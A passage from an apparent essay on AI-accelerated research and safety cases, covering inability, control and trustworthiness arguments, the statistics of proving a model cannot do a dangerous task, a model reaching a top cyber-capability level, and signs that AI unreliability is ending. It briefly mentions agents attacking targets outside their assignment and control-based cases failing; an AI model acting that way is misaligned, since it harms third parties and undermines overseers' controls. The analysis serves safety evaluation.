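$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}.$$

If AI makes 90% of research work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about five times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would limit the gain to a factor of ten. So human judgement can be a bottleneck and still leave room for a large acceleration, during which researchers might learn how to train judgement into AI.

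Real gains are probably smaller. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what it would be without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects the supply of computing power to limit progress too.

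### Inability as a ground for safety

AI developers themselves use a version of the unreliability argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for such a case. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, people may have strong enough controls on it, it may be trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers may vouch for it.

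Inability is the easiest of these to argue for while models are weak, because developers can test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones will need other arguments as systems cross dangerous thresholds. Developers who argue this way rely on premise 1 without premise 4. They claim only that today's model is not capable enough, so they have to test the next one.

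Showing that a model can't do a task also takes more evidence than showing that it is unreliable at it. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 100 independent test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who wants to show inability therefore needs many runs, or good evidence that the model lacks some essential skill.

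GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly such shortcomings can disappear. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed on the Zero Energy network, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. According to OpenAI, preliminary evidence suggested on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in the company's framework for dangerous abilities. Axios reported that on 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

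Once OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable, it had to rely on controls. After the August evidence, it required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the restriction mainly changed which models OpenAI trained, rather than how much it trained.

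A safety case based on controls can also fail, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but it doesn't depend on the model staying bad at something the developer is trying to improve.

### Signs that the shortcoming is ending

Someone who relies on premise 4 should be able to name the evidence that would change their mind. Several measurements would show that the protection was disappearing:

- Agents succeed in at least 99 of 100 repeated runs on varied tasks that take people a day or more, including tasks that a computer can't mark.
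- In a larger set of tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors accept most of the agents' papers, and the agents abandon failing approaches without anyone telling them to.
- People rarely need to intervene in research tasks that take several days, and outside evaluators confirm that the results are good. Fewer interventions alone might mean only that people had stopped checking.
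- Agents do well in simulated negotiations and conflicts against skilled people who are trying to deceive them.

Other changes would make AI safer. Agents might become much better at recognising which of their answers are wrong before they act. They might attack targets outside their assignment less often even as they become more skilled at attacking. Major benchmarks might start to penalise wrong answers more heavily than "I don't know".

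These two groups of changes may not happen at the same time. An agent could learn to win negotiations long before it learned when to stop, especially if developers found winning easier to score. People outside the companies might also notice the changes late, because much of the best evidence about AI research comes from the developers' own records, and developers choose what to publish.
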